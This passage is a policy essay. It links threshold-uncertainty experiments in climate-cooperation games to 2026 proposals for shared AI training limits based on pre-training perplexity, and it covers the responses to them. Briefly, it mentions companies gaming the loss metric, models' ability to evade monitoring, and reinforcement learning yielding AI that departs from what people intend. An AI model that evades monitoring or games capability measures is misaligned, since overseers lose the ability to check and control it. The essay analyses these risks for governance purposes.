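In other groups, the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had paid. Within this range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, a buyer got back €0.20 for €1, while the group as a whole gained €2. Everyone would be better off if all the players bought more chips, but each would do better individually by leaving the purchases to the others. Because of the uncertainty, the risk fell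 gradually with each chip instead of dropping at a known number, so no single contribution decided the outcome.

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) added groups with no threshold, only the gradual benefit of each chip.

| | No threshold | Threshold somewhere from 100 to 200 | Threshold at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group | 100 chips | 200 | 150 |
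| Average target proposed | 116 | 166 | 152 |
| Average total contributed | 49 | 77 | 151 |
| Players who kept their pledge or gave more | 33% | 18% | 98% |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | – | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The 2012 study also varied the size of the loss, from €10 to €20, which made no significant difference. Counting those groups too, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, while none of the 20 that didn't know it did. In the two failures with a known threshold, a single player had broken a pledge. The figures for the two threshold columns are the same in both papers, so the 2014 study appears to reuse the earlier sessions for them and doesn't count as a second test.

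Players in these games still contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. Talking about a danger point may therefore help even when nobody knows where it is, although the extra contributions fell far short of what was needed.

Under the payoffs of the 2012 game, a selfish player will buy a €1 chip only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about six percentage points. That requires a range of possible thresholds no wider than about 16 chips, or 150 plus or minus 8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether there is such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. In a later experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), an early warning improved cooperation when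 it narrowed the uncertainty to within 10% of the true value, but not when it narrowed it to within 30%. Even the 10% warning did not reliably help. Research that makes a threshold somewhat less uncertain may therefore do nothing for cooperation unless it narrows the range enough.

The students played once for a few euros, whereas the leading AI developers are few in number, deal with each other repeatedly and can respond if one breaks a promise, which should make cooperation easier. But the temptation to break a promise may also be much greater for AI companies. A student who held back chips gained only the money saved, while a company that keeps going when its rivals stop could take their customers. The difference between 18 of 20 and none of 20 is too large to be chance, but it is evidence about incentives rather than a forecast for AI.

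### Limits shared between AI developers

OpenAI made a proposal of this kind in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued for comparing developers by the perplexity of their models after pre-training, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss that Du and colleagues used to study sudden abilities. Lower values of both are better. A loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms, would mean that a model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

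In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone.

Pachocki gives a narrow range for the threshold's location and is unsure mainly about the consequences. This looks promising, because uncertainty about consequences did not reduce cooperation in the experiments. But the range comes from extrapolating recent progress, and it is an estimate of where new abilities may appear. Nobody has evidence that harm jumps at the same place.

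Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea of capability limits on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and base the first one on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible because developers can test their monitoring without first finding out where harm begins. OpenAI also argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

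Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. The lack of a natural penalty may be the most serious weakness of a limit that companies choose. A developer that trains slightly past the limit will probably notice no harm and gain an advantage, so somebody has to punish violations.

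In Anthropic's answer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan's main objection is that pre-training loss misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

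Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Anthropic would therefore also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

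Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second would seem much closer to the limit. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan likewise says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

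Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every company. They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, so auditors would need to inspect training data and methods for subtler tricks.

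A limit on computing power would be easier to verify, but Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter because computing power is such a loose guide to risk. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit at that level would have missed those models.

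A successful cap could itself cause a jump. Larsen and colleagues explain that if companies keep improving their methods while a cap stops them from using the results, a company that breaks the cap, or moves first when it loosens, could catch up very quickly. At the current pace, time horizons more than triple in six months, so if a cap blocked all of that progress, a developer that recovered it in one model would more than triple the horizon in a single release. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would give more time and developers could avoid the jump by raising the cap gradually. They would prefer to restrict research into better training methods as well.

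Anthropic already says it cannot follow some of its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, which puts it in the position of a player who expects the others to fall short. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was worthwhile as long as others joined. A treaty on oil tankers set technical standards that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them. For AI, governments could allow sales of advanced chips only to developers that accept an agreed limit and outside audits, or large customers could insist on a common monitoring standard. Neither measure requires anyone to know where harm would jump. But the loss from being shut out must exceed the gain from going ahead alone, which could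 be very large for a company with the most capable model.
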